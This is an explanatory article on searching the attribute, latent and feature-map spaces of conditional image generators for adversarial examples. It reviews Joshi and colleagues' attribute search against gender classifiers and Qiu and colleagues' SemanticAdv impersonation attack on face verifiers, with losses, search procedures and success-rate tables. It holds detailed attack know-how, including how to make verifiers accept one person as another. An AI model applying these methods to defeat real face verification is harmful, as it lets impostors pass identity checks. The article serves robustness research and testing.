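# Searching for adversarial examples by interpolation in the attribute and latent space of conditional generators

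## What is searched, and what counts as a success

An adversarial example is an input, found by searching, that a machine learning model gets wrong but a person would judge correctly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, models that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The best-known way to make an adversarial example is to alter the pixels of a photograph very slightly. Another way, which dates from about 2017, uses a conditional generator, a model that turns a description, such as a class label or a list of facial attributes, into an image. The searcher changes the description, or the random numbers that the generator also takes as input, and generates images until the model under test (the target model) gives a wrong answer. Often the search uses interpolation, which means trying blends of two points, such as a face's own attributes and the same attributes plus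 eyeglasses. Attackers can use the method to get past a classifier, and testers can use it to find out which natural-looking variations a classifier handles badly.

### The pixel attack and its bound

The pixel attack starts from an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for a perturbation $\delta$, an array of small numbers to add to the pixels, that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y).$$

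The loss $L$ rises as the target model's answer moves away from $y$, and $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change. Researchers measure that size with an $L_p$ norm: $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel, $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed. The simplest solver, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, takes a single step,

$$x' = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

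which nudges every pixel by $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Each nudge is tiny, but an image has thousands of pixels and the effects add up. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, show a photograph of a robin that the classifier VGG-19 labelled correctly with 98.23% confidence. After changes of at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel, too faint for a person to notice, the same network put it in a wrong category.

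The bound keeps the change hard to see and also preserves the label. A robin whose picture has barely changed is still a robin, so nobody needs to check that the label still applies.

By 2018 some researchers thought the bound was the wrong rule. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that $L_p$ norms are a poor measure of visible change. Hardly anyone will notice if a whole photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images the shift is a large perturbation in every $L_p$ norm. Images at the same $L_2$ distance from an original can look almost identical to it or plainly damaged. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could tell from the original, and found none. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the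 picture, because his viewers will tolerate it. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Their list of attackers runs from people who must leave no detectable trace to people who may submit anything. Search through a generator mostly suits attackers between these extremes, who must preserve the content of a given picture or may build any picture that looks real.

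Another reason to search beyond small perturbations is that defences against them may not stop larger changes. Adversarial training teaches a classifier on attacked images, but training against small changes need not help with large ones. Certified defences prove that no perturbation smaller than $\epsilon$ can change the classifier's answer on a given image, but the proof does not cover larger perturbations. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, illustrate the difference with stop signs. An attacker limited to perturbations can add stickers or graffiti to an existing sign, while one without that limit can manufacture a new sign, in a different font or size, that people still read as a stop sign.

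### Two definitions

Song and colleagues wrote the two ideas down as sets. Let $f$ be the target model, and let $o$ be an oracle, an idealised judge that gives an image the label people would give it. The oracle has answers only for a set $\mathcal{O}$ of images that look realistic to people, so television static is outside the discussion. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a collection of labelled images, usually the test set. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are

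$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x\in\mathcal{O} \mid \exists x'\in\mathcal{T}:\ \|x-x'\|\le\epsilon \ \wedge\ f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\neq f(x)\},$$

and the unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x\in\mathcal{O} \mid o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

$\mathcal{A}_p$ contains the images that the model misclassifies and that lie within $\epsilon$ of a correctly classified test image to which people give the same label. $\mathcal{A}_u$ contains all images that people and the model label differently ($o(x)\neq f(x)$), so it includes every member of $\mathcal{A}_p$. It can also include images outside $\mathcal{A}_p$. For example, a newly made image of a stop sign that resembles no test image can be in $\mathcal{A}_u$ while lying outside $\mathcal{A}_p$ for any small $\epsilon$.

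$\mathcal{A}_u$ includes every mistake a classifier makes on an ordinary photograph, so a working definition adds that someone searched for the example on purpose. A search through a particular generator reaches only the images in $\mathcal{A}_u$ that it can produce, and the generator probably can't produce most of the noisy images in $\mathcal{A}_p$. A generator search can therefore fail on a picture where a pixel attack succeeds, even though the generator search has the looser definition of success.

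Other papers use the word "unrestricted" differently. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) uses it for large, visible modifications that don't change how a person interprets the picture. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) has a stricter definition, which starts from a reference image that the model classifies correctly and a transformation that no pixel-space norm bound describes. People must still give the altered image the same label, and the model must misclassify it. People's average rating of how modified the image looks must also be within a tolerance of their rating of originals, which the study sets at 0.2. This last condition again requires the changes to be imperceptible, but tests this with human raters instead of a norm. The definition also excludes images made from scratch, as Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge, which are the images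 Song and colleagues had in mind. Song's wider sense is more useful for generator search, although people may or may not notice an edit that is "unrestricted" in that sense.

### Conditional generators, and where a search can move

A generator is a learned function from numbers to images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator produces images from random numbers, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's scores. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a more compact array of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that array.

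This literature uses two forms of conditional generator. Song and colleagues use $g(z,y)$, where the label $y$ fixes the class, for instance which digit to produce, and the latent code $z$ determines everything else, such as slant and stroke width. The entries of $z$ have no human names. The other form, $G(x,c)$, is an editor. It takes an existing image $x$ and an attribute vector $c$, with one number for each human-named property, and returns the image altered to match $c$. Many such editors contain an encoder that passes an array, called a feature map, to a decoder.

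So a search can move in the attribute vector, the latent code or the feature map. The attribute vector is the smallest, and its changes are easy to interpret. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use one editor with 13 attributes, where a move might mean more eyeglasses or lighter hair. The latent code is larger and harder to interpret. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used 64 numbers for handwritten digits and 128 for small colour photographs of churches and towers, each with 12,288 pixel values. The feature map gives the most freedom, since it has a height, a width and a stack of channels. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, blend the feature maps of an image and its edited version with a separate weight for every entry, whereas a blend of two attribute vectors has a single weight.

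All three spaces are useful to search because a small step in one of them tends to give another plausible picture, while a random step in pixel space gives noise. Realistic images occupy a thin region of all possible images, called the data manifold, and a good generator's outputs stay close to it. With an ideal generator, every $g(z,y)$ would be a realistic image that people label $y$, and every realistic image would be some $g(z,y)$. One could then, in principle, list all the unrestricted adversarial examples by finding each $z$ and $y$ with $f(g(z,y))\neq y$. Real generators sometimes fail to produce the intended class, which causes much of the difficulty in this field.

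### The loop

Nearly all the methods share one procedure.

1. Propose a point: an attribute vector, a blend of feature maps or a latent code. The starting point may be random, as in Song and colleagues' work, or it may be the point that reproduces a given picture. Zhao and colleagues train an extra network, an inverter, to find that point.
2. Generate the image.
3. Query the target model with it.
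4. Compute a loss from the model's answer. For a search that wants an image of class $y_{\text{source}}$ to come out as $y_{\text{target}}$, the core of Song and colleagues' loss is $-\log f(y_{\text{target}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}}))$, which falls as the model grows more confident in the wrong label. Further terms can keep the point near its start or protect image quality.
5. Move to a point that should have a lower loss, and repeat until the answer is wrong or the budget runs out.

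The last step depends on what the searcher can see of the target model. White-box access means access to its gradients. The chain rule then gives the direction in which to move,

$$\nabla_z L = \Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x L .$$

The factor on the right is the gradient used in a pixel attack, which gives how the loss changes with each pixel. Multiplying it by the generator's derivatives converts it into a change in the latent code and removes any part that the generator cannot produce. The same formula holds with $c$ or the blending weights in place of $z$.

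With black-box access, the search has no gradients and must rely on the model's outputs. Zhao and colleagues sample latent codes around the starting point and widen the range until a sample changes the output. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves a population of codes for a conditional GAN. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, separate score-based attacks, which use the model's output probabilities, from decision-based attacks, which get only the predicted label.

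A searcher can also run the whole loop on a different model, called a surrogate, and then try the finished image on the target. This search requires no queries to the target, and if the image succeeds there, the success is called transfer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists transfer under its own heading, alongside white-box and black-box attacks.

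### The two conditions of success

A search succeeds when the target model misclassifies an image that people still give its original label. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) used this criterion to set the rules of a contest. Attackers could submit any image. They won if human judges unanimously agreed that it was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle and the defending model confidently gave it the other label. The model could abstain on uncertain inputs.

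The judges are needed because the change to the image is no longer bounded. Under a small $\epsilon$, the second condition is almost always met, since the altered image keeps the original's label. A generator doesn't ensure this. It may produce a bad 5 that people read as a 3, and a classifier that outputs "3" has then made no mistake. Zhao and colleagues say that their method assumes the class stays the same when the step is small, and they reasonably add that a pixel attack with a large $\epsilon$ rests on the same assumption. One of the changes that moved their classifier from "church" to "tower" turned a tree into a tower, so it is hard to call the new answer an error.

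A second classifier can help preserve the label during the search, and Song and colleagues include one in their loss, but it can also make errors. For the final count, they asked five crowd workers about each image and took the majority vote. Attribute editing reduces the risk of changing the label by using only edits that should not affect it. Qiu and colleagues, whose main target is face verification, edit only 17 attributes of expression and hair colour that do not change a person's identity. Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task, and an edit that preserves identity may well change the correct label in age classification.

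### Reading a success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the target model gives the kind of wrong answer sought. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because it requires a specific one, such as "dog" for an image of a cat. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, as with the gender classifier that Joshi and colleagues attack, because only one wrong answer is possible.

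Published success rates do not all measure the same thing. The formula in Guo and colleagues' survey divides the number of misclassified examples by the total number of examples and does not include human judgments. A generator can therefore score high even if its images no longer belong to the intended class. In one experiment, Song and colleagues collected only images that the target model had misclassified and reported the share that people assigned to the intended class, so their figure measures how often the label was preserved.

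Gilmer and colleagues give a check on reported results that needs no new experiment. An attacker with more access or fewer constraints can always do what a more limited attacker does, so a white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, and an untargeted attack at least as well as a targeted one. If a paper reports the opposite, the most likely explanation is that the stronger attack's search got stuck.

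### The first four methods

The first of the four was Zhao and colleagues' natural adversarial examples, posted in 2017 and presented at a conference in 2018. Their GAN took no class label, and they searched its latent code near that of a given image or sentence. Song and colleagues (2018) conditioned the generator on a label and removed the need for a starting image. They first called the results generative adversarial examples and later "unrestricted", a name that Brown and colleagues were using at the same time. In 2019 Joshi and colleagues searched the attribute vector of face editors instead. Qiu and colleagues, working concurrently, searched the feature map because they considered blending attributes less flexible and less effective. Later work mostly replaced the generator. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) traces the shift to diffusion models,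 which build an image by removing noise step by step and had overtaken GANs in image quality. The places to search stayed the same. Chen and colleagues, for example, adjust the latents between denoising steps and, in one variant, also adjust the numerical form of the text description.

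## Searching the attribute vector

To make a gender classifier fail, Joshi and colleagues searched over only one to six numbers in the attribute vector $c$ of a face editor $G(x,c)$, whereas a pixel attack on the same images could change 196,608 numbers.

### How the editors separate attributes from the face

The search needs an editor that can change one attribute of a face and leave the rest alone. Such an editor is hard to train because photograph collections rarely show the same person with and without each attribute. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour et al., 2017) uses CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. Its editor has an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, and the decoder is trained to reproduce a photograph $x$ from the code $E(x)$ and the true attributes $y$. This training alone is not enough, because the code already contains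 attributes such as eyeglasses. The decoder therefore learns to ignore $y$, and changing $y$ later has no effect.

The solution was to remove the attributes from the code. A second network, the discriminator, tries to predict the attributes from $E(x)$, and the encoder learns to make it fail. For each image the encoder and decoder minimise

$$\|D(E(x),y)-x\|_2^2-\lambda\log P\big(1-y\mid E(x)\big),$$

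where $P$ is the discriminator's probability and $1-y$ is the opposite of the true attributes. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second favours codes that mislead the discriminator. If the code carries no information about eyeglasses, the decoder has to get it from the attribute vector. A large $\lambda$ removes too much else and blurs the picture, while a small one gives weak edits. The attributes are all 0 or 1 in training, but afterwards a user can supply any number, like someone moving a slider (a fader) on a mixing desk.

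He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) thought this constraint removes too much information, because a face's attributes are closely tied to its other features. *AttGAN* leaves the code unconstrained and checks the output instead. An attribute classifier has to detect the requested attributes in the edited image, and a discriminator has to classify the image as real. When the requested attributes are the face's own, the output also has to match the original face.

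Fader edits often looked fake even before anyone had optimised them against a classifier. Lample and colleagues showed crowd workers 64-by-64-pixel images and asked whether each was a real photograph. In the eyeglasses test, the workers judged 78.8% of the faces real when the network had only reconstructed them, but 45.3% when it had added or removed glasses. For smiles, the share fell from 75.2% to 31.4%.

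### The loss and the search

Joshi and colleagues start from a trained editor and keep its weights, and those of the target model, fixed. They have white-box access. Their loss adapts one that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed for pixel attacks:

$$\ell(c)=\max\Big(0,\ f_i(G(x,c))-\max_{t\neq i}f_t(G(x,c))\Big).$$

Here $f_i$ is the target model's score for the original class $i$, and $f_t$ is its score for another class $t$. The loss measures how far the original class's score is ahead of the others, and it reaches zero when another class's score matches it. Each round backpropagates the loss through the target model and then through the editor, which reduces the gradient from one entry per pixel value to one per attribute. Only $c$ is updated. The search stops as soon as the target model's prediction differs from its prediction on the original photograph.

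The paper prints the two scores in the loss in the opposite order. That version is zero whenever the classifier is right, so the search would have no gradient to follow. The published algorithm starts with the loss at infinity and runs until the loss reaches zero, which fits the order given here, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

According to the supplement, Joshi and colleagues updated $c$ with Adam, a standard gradient optimiser, and kept each attribute between −3 and 3 for Fader Networks and between −1 and 1 for AttGAN. A Fader Network takes each attribute as a pair $(1-a,\,a)$, which in training is always $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. If the search reaches the upper limit of $a=3$, the network receives $(-2,3)$, which is far outside its training values.

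Joshi and colleagues tried Fader Networks in several arrangements. The simplest uses an editor for a single attribute, such as eyeglasses. Multi-attribute editors control three attributes at once, but they were hard to train, which the researchers attributed to the strong links between facial features. They therefore also built cascades, in which each single-attribute editor passes its output to the next and the search adjusts all the attribute values together. Every pass loses some detail, so the cascaded faces were blurrier.

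### Why the number and range of attributes matter

An invented example with two attributes shows what the search gains from more attributes and wider limits. Suppose the target model's score for the correct class is

$$s=1.5-0.8a-0.5b,$$

and it makes an error when $s$ falls below zero. Let $a$ be eyeglasses and $b$ be age, with 0 for the original face and 1 for a full edit of the kind the editor saw in training.

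If both attributes must stay between 0 and 1, the lowest score is $1.5-0.8-0.5=0.2$, so the search fails however good the optimiser is. Changing eyeglasses alone lowers the score only to 0.7, and changing age alone lowers it only to 1.0. Because the reductions add up, a third attribute with a weight of 0.4 would bring the lowest score to −0.2, which is enough to cause an error.

Widening the range has a similar effect. With $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 2, the lowest score is $1.5-1.6-1.0=-1.1$, and the search succeeds easily. But a value of 2 represents twice the change between a face without glasses and a face with them. The editor wasn't trained on such faces and may produce heavy black smears around the eyes. Joshi and colleagues show single-attribute edits with broadly similar, severe artefacts that the target model still classified correctly. They took this to suggest that requiring naturalness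 might itself be a defence. The edits also show that restricting the search to an editor's outputs doesn't guarantee a realistic face.

A real classifier's score is not a linear function of the attributes, so a gradient search can get stuck, which could not happen in the example. Joshi and colleagues also studied the effect of dimension and nonlinearity on synthetic data.

### Results on faces

The target classifier was a small network with three convolutional layers, ordinary for 2019 but much simpler than current vision models. Joshi and colleagues report its accuracy on unaltered test images as 99.7%, although their supplement says 95.6%. They ran each search on 500 randomly chosen CelebA test images and measured how often the classifier was still right. As a simple baseline, they drew ten random attribute vectors for each image and kept the one with the highest loss.

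| Editor | Attributes searched | Accuracy after gradient search (%) | Accuracy after worst of ten random draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, single | Eyeglasses | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Fader, single | Age | 35.0 | 96.0 |
| Fader, single | Nose shape | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| Fader, multi | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0 | 89.0 |
| Fader, multi | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Fader, multi | Eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3.0 | 87.0 |
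| Fader, cascade | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0 | 55.6 |
| Fader, cascade | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0 | 93.0 |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4 | 40.4 |

The Fader results mostly fit the idea that more attributes make a stronger attack. Editing eyeglasses alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52% and editing age alone reduced it to 35%, while a search over both plus smiling reduced it to 3%. The comparison isn't clean, because the single-attribute editors came from Lample and colleagues, while Joshi's group trained the multi-attribute ones. The two cascades don't fit the pattern, since they reduced accuracy only to 18% and 20% even though both include nose shape, which reduced it to 14% on its own. The extra editors may have made the gradient harder to follow.

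An age classifier with the same architecture was more robust than the gender classifier. The supplement reports 48 to 70% accuracy after single-attribute searches and 7 to 28% after multi-attribute ones, so searching more attributes lowered accuracy further for both classifiers.

In the random baseline for the single and multi-attribute Fader editors, the classifier was still right on 81 to 96% of the images after the worst of ten random edits. Most of the drop in accuracy under the search therefore came from searching for attribute values, rather than from distortion that these editors add with any edit.

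The results differed for AttGAN. With five attributes, random guessing reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while the gradient search reduced it only to 70.4%. Attribute values that caused errors therefore existed for about two thirds of the images, but the gradient search found them for less than a third. The gradient search probably got stuck, according to Gilmer and colleagues' rule for interpreting such results.

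Joshi and colleagues attribute a fall of nearly 30 points in accuracy to adding eyebrows as a sixth attribute, but the fall probably has more to do with how well the optimiser ran. A six-attribute search can leave the eyebrows alone, and ten random draws over the other five attributes had already done better than the gradient search over all six.

Random guessing does well when errors fill a large part of the space. In the invented example with both attributes between 0 and 2, the score is negative over 37.5% of the square, so the chance that ten random draws all miss is less than 1%. Random guessing can also work when errors are less common. If each AttGAN edit had the same independent chance of causing an error, a chance of about 11% would be enough to produce the 32.8% figure.

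### The comparison with pixel attacks

Joshi and colleagues also compared their method with pixel attacks and concluded that it outperformed several of them. To make the comparison fair, they set the $L_\infty$ bound for the pixel attacks to 1.74, the largest change to any pixel value in their multi-attribute examples.

| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single-attribute search | 14.01 |
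| Best multi-attribute search | 1.00 |
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | 91.6 |
| Projected gradient descent | 26.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.00 |

According to the supplement, Joshi and colleagues scaled their images from −1 for black to 1 for white, so the bound of 1.74 is 87% of the full range. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is about 222 brightness levels, compared with at most 4 for the robin in Guo and colleagues' example.

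This bound is so loose that any pixel value between −0.74 and 0.74 can move to any other value on the scale. A black pixel can rise to 0.74, and a white one can drop to −0.74. An attacker could replace a woman's photograph with any man's photograph at 74% contrast and still satisfy the bound. So a pixel attack that works properly should reduce the classifier's accuracy to near zero, as the Carlini-Wagner attack did.

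The other two scores suggest that those attacks were badly suited to this test. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes a single step based on a gradient that describes only small changes. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and should have been able to reach almost any image, so its 26.2% probably reflects poorly chosen settings. The table shows that attribute search can defeat this classifier, but not that it is stronger than pixel attacks. A comparison at a bound small enough to keep pixel changes faint would also be uninformative, because adding eyeglasses always exceeds such a bound.

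### Entangled attributes

Attributes are entangled when changing one in the editor also changes others. This usually happens because the attributes are correlated in the training photographs. He and colleagues describe an earlier editor, VAE/GAN, which represents an attribute by the difference between the average codes of faces with and without it. Most blond people in its training set were women, so adding blond hair to a man's face also made it look like a woman's.

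This is a serious problem for a search against a gender classifier. If the edit called "hair colour" makes a man look like a woman, the classifier's new answer is correct and the search has found no error. Joshi and colleagues never edit gender directly when they attack the gender classifier, but they acknowledge that facial attributes are hard to separate. Some of their attributes, such as a moustache, would affect people's judgment of gender even if the editor changed nothing else. They measure the target model's accuracy, but not how many of the edited faces people would still give the original label. An accuracy of 1% therefore means that the search changed nearly every answer, but the share of genuine errors could be well below 99%.

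In the two-attribute example, suppose that moving $a$ also changes how people see the face, and that their score for the original label is $1.2-0.7a$. At $a=b=2$ the model's score is −1.1 and the people's score is −0.2, so both scores give the new label. Plain gradient descent from the original face crosses the model's boundary earlier, at about $a=1.35$ and $b=0.84$, where the people's score is still 0.26, so that point is an adversarial example. A search that stops at the first wrong answer, as Joshi's does, is therefore less likely to change the true label than one that looks for the lowest score. The random baseline keeps the worst of its ten draws, so it may have changed more true labels than the gradient search, which could account for some of its success with AttGAN.

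Better editors reduce entanglement. *MaskFaceGAN* (2023) uses an attribute classifier and a face parser, a network that marks out the regions of a face, to constrain edits to local attributes. The paper reports considerably less entanglement than in competing editors, at a resolution of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Confining an edit to one region should help more with noses and eyebrows than with age, which shows all over the face.

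### Named attributes as a diagnosis

An attribute search shows which attribute was changed, whereas a pixel attack yields a pattern of noise. This makes attribute search attractive for testing, because an engineer who learns that a classifier fails when people put on glasses knows which photographs to collect next. Joshi's results on single attributes could be read this way, with nose shape as the greatest of the classifier's three weaknesses and eyeglasses as the least. But the search picks the worst value for each picture, possibly far outside the normal range, so its success rate doesn't measure how often the classifier fails on ordinary noses. The name of an edit can also be wrong. When Lample and colleagues asked crowd workers about faces whose attributes they had swapped, the workers saw the intended change in 97.1% of cases for smiles, but only 76.6% for eyeglasses and 66.2% for an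 open or closed mouth.

More recent work on diagnosis relies less on worst cases. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) generates images in which named factors vary, and applies two tests to each factor. A coverage test checks whether performance drops at values that were rare or absent in the training data. A shortcut test checks whether the model depends on a factor that should be irrelevant, using analysis of variance with a correction for testing many factors. If the coverage test is positive, the remedy is more varied synthetic data at those rare or absent values. If only the shortcut test is positive, the remedy is training on pairs of images that differ only in that factor, so that the model learns to represent both alike.

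This procedure measures average effects across many images, while Joshi's search looks for one damaging combination in a single image. An error that needs glasses, pale skin and an unusual nose together will show up only faintly in an average over each factor. The search can find such an error, but it can miss effects that appear across many images, and the combination it finds may be so rare that it hardly matters in use. Matched pairs also depend on disentangled editing, because the comparison can't isolate either factor if the generator changes a second one along with the first.

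All these methods can test only the attributes that somebody thought to include. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) finds others by showing ten sampled images to GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), and asking what they have in common that might make a classifier get them wrong, such as the environment. This needs no attribute list, but the answer is a guess about the cause. To test a suggestion such as fog, one would still have to add fog to clear images, keep everything else the same, and see whether the classifier's answers change.

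## Interpolating between an image and its edited version

Joshi and colleagues found attribute values that changed a gender classifier's prediction on almost every face. Qiu and colleagues tried a similar search against face verifiers, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. When they blended the editor's attribute vectors, the search failed on more than 99% of faces. When they blended its feature maps instead, the search succeeded on every face. They called this method SemanticAdv and presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020.

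### Impersonating a chosen person

A face verifier converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for photographs of the same person. It accepts a pair if the distance between the two embeddings is below a threshold $\kappa$. Operators choose the threshold by its false-positive rate, the share of pairs of different people that the verifier accepts. For the verifier that Qiu and colleagues studied most, a rate of one in 1,000 corresponds to a threshold of 1.244, and a rate of one in 10,000 to 0.597. The stricter threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine pairs, and the verifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs falls from 98.8% to 92.8%.

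The attack starts from a photograph $x$ of one person and a photograph $x_{\text{tgt}}$ of another. It succeeds if the verifier accepts an altered version of $x$ as the person in $x_{\text{tgt}}$. Qiu and colleagues tested it on 1,280 people from CelebA against four verifiers. All four were ResNets, a standard type of deep image network, two with 50 layers and two with 101. One verifier of each size was trained with a softmax loss, which treats every person as a class, and the other with a cosine loss, which also requires a clear gap in angle between different people's embeddings.

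The group used StarGAN as the editor, which handles many attributes with a single network, and retrained it on faces of 112 by 112 pixels. Each search turns on or off one of the 17 attributes, such as pale skin, eyeglasses or a smile.

### One weight or 401,408

Let $c$ be the face's own attribute vector and $c_{\text{new}}$ the same vector with one attribute switched. Attribute-space interpolation blends the two with a single weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

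$$c^*=\alpha\,c+(1-\alpha)\,c_{\text{new}},\qquad x^*=G(x,c^*).$$

The editor reproduces the original face at $\alpha=1$ and applies the full edit at $\alpha=0$. Values in between give a partial edit, such as slightly paler skin.

Feature-map interpolation splits the editor into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the photograph twice, once with each attribute vector, and the search blends the two feature maps that come out:

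$$f^*=\beta\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c_{\text{new}}),\qquad x^*=G_{\text{dec}}(f^*).$$

Here $\beta$ is a tensor with the same shape as the feature maps, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights again lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a feature map had only two entries, $(2,5)$ for the original face and $(3,1)$ for the edited one. Interpolating with a single weight reaches only points on the straight line between these, such as the midpoint $(2.5,3)$. With a separate weight for each entry, the first can take any value from 2 to 3 and the second any value from 1 to 5, so the search covers a rectangle. One corner, $(2,1)$, combines the first entry of the original face with the second entry of the edited one. Changing the amount of pale skin or eyeglasses may never produce this combination.

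Qiu and colleagues chose a layer they call $f_0$, the last one before the decoder enlarges the feature map. Their supplement gives its size as 512 channels of 28 by 28 entries, so $\beta$ contains $512\times28\times28=401{,}408$ weights. The final image has $112\times112\times3=37{,}632$ pixel values, so feature-map interpolation adjusts over ten times as many numbers as a pixel attack does. But each entry must stay between its values for the original and edited faces, so a weight has no effect where the two maps agree.

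StarGAN introduces small errors even when no attribute changes. To reduce them, Qiu and colleagues first look for a slightly different input $x'$ whose reconstruction $G(x',c)$ matches the photograph $x$, then use $x'$ for the blend.

### The loss and the smoothness penalty

The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\{\kappa,\ \Phi(x^*,x_{\text{tgt}})\}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(\beta),$$

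where $\Phi$ is the distance between the embeddings of the blended face and the target person. A smaller distance brings the face closer to acceptance. Once the distance has dropped to $\kappa$, the first term cannot fall any further, so the search has no reason to move the face closer still. This matters later for transfer.

The number $\lambda$ determines how much the penalty counts, and the penalty is

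$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(\beta)=\sum_{h,w}\|\beta_{h+1,w}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2+\sum_{h,w}\|\beta_{h,w+1}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2,$$

where $\beta_{h,w}$ stands for the 512 weights at row $h$ and column $w$. The penalty grows when neighbouring locations have different weights, which discourages a speckled blend. Qiu and colleagues describe it as favouring patches of constant weight, but a squared penalty favours gradual change. If a weight goes from 0 to 1 in one step, the penalty is 1, while ten steps of 0.1 add up to only 0.1.

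The penalty compares the weights at neighbouring locations but not the weights of different channels at the same location. A blend that is perfectly smooth across the picture can therefore have 512 different weights, one per channel, whereas attribute-space interpolation has only one.

### How often the two blends succeeded

Qiu and colleagues ran 17 feature-map searches for each person, one per attribute, and counted successes in three ways. "Best" requires at least one of the 17 searches to succeed, "worst" requires all of them to, and "average" is the mean success rate over the 17. They also tested the fully edited images without any search. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the false-positive rate in the first column.

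| False-positive rate | Images tested | 50 layers, softmax | 101 layers, softmax | 50 layers, cosine | 101 layers, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Plain edit, best | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Attribute-space interpolation | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Feature-map interpolation, best | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Feature-map interpolation, average | 98.98 | 99.29 | 99.97 | 99.99 |
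| 1 in 1,000 | Feature-map interpolation, worst | 91.95 | 93.98 | 99.53 | 99.77 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Plain edit, best | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Feature-map interpolation, best | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Feature-map interpolation, average | 83.53 | 76.64 | 95.57 | 91.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Feature-map interpolation, worst | 33.59 | 19.84 | 67.03 | 48.67 |

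The first two rows are identical, so searching over $\alpha$ seems to have gained nothing over applying the edit in full. With 1,280 people, 0.08% is one person and 0.31% is four.

Even these few successes may be due to chance. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, a verifier would accept one or two of 1,280 pairs of strangers without any attack. The 101-layer cosine verifier accepted three people when StarGAN had only reconstructed their faces, and four after the best of 17 edits.

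Feature-map interpolation worked for every person at both thresholds, provided the attacker could choose the attribute. The cosine verifiers were slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs at the looser threshold than the softmax verifiers of the same size, but the attack succeeded against the cosine verifiers more often.

Qiu and colleagues also compared layers of the editor, using the 101-layer softmax verifier. The layers $f_{-2}$ and $f_{-1}$ are between the encoder's last reduction in size and $f_0$, while $f_1$ and $f_2$ follow the decoder's first and second enlargements.

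| False-positive rate | $f_{-2}$ | $f_{-1}$ | $f_0$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Attribute vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.38 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.69 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 59.53 | 98.44 | 99.45 | 97.58 | 73.52 | 0.00 |

The layers perform almost equally at the looser threshold, but the middle layers do best at the stricter one, so having more weights is not enough. Layer $f_2$ has 128 channels of 112 by 112 entries, about 1.6 million weights, and does much worse than $f_0$, which has a quarter as many. A likely reason is that $f_2$ is close to the output, where blending feature maps does little more than mix what is already visible in the two pictures. At $f_{-2}$ the editor has only begun to process the new attribute, so the two maps may differ too little for the search to reach many different images. Qiu and colleagues say only that $f_0$ still represents semantic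 information well.

The 99.45% for $f_0$ is slightly below the 100% in the first table, but the difference is seven people out of 1,280, too few to affect the comparison.

### Why attribute search worked for Joshi

Joshi's experiment and Qiu's differ in their goal, in the number of attributes and in the range of values allowed.

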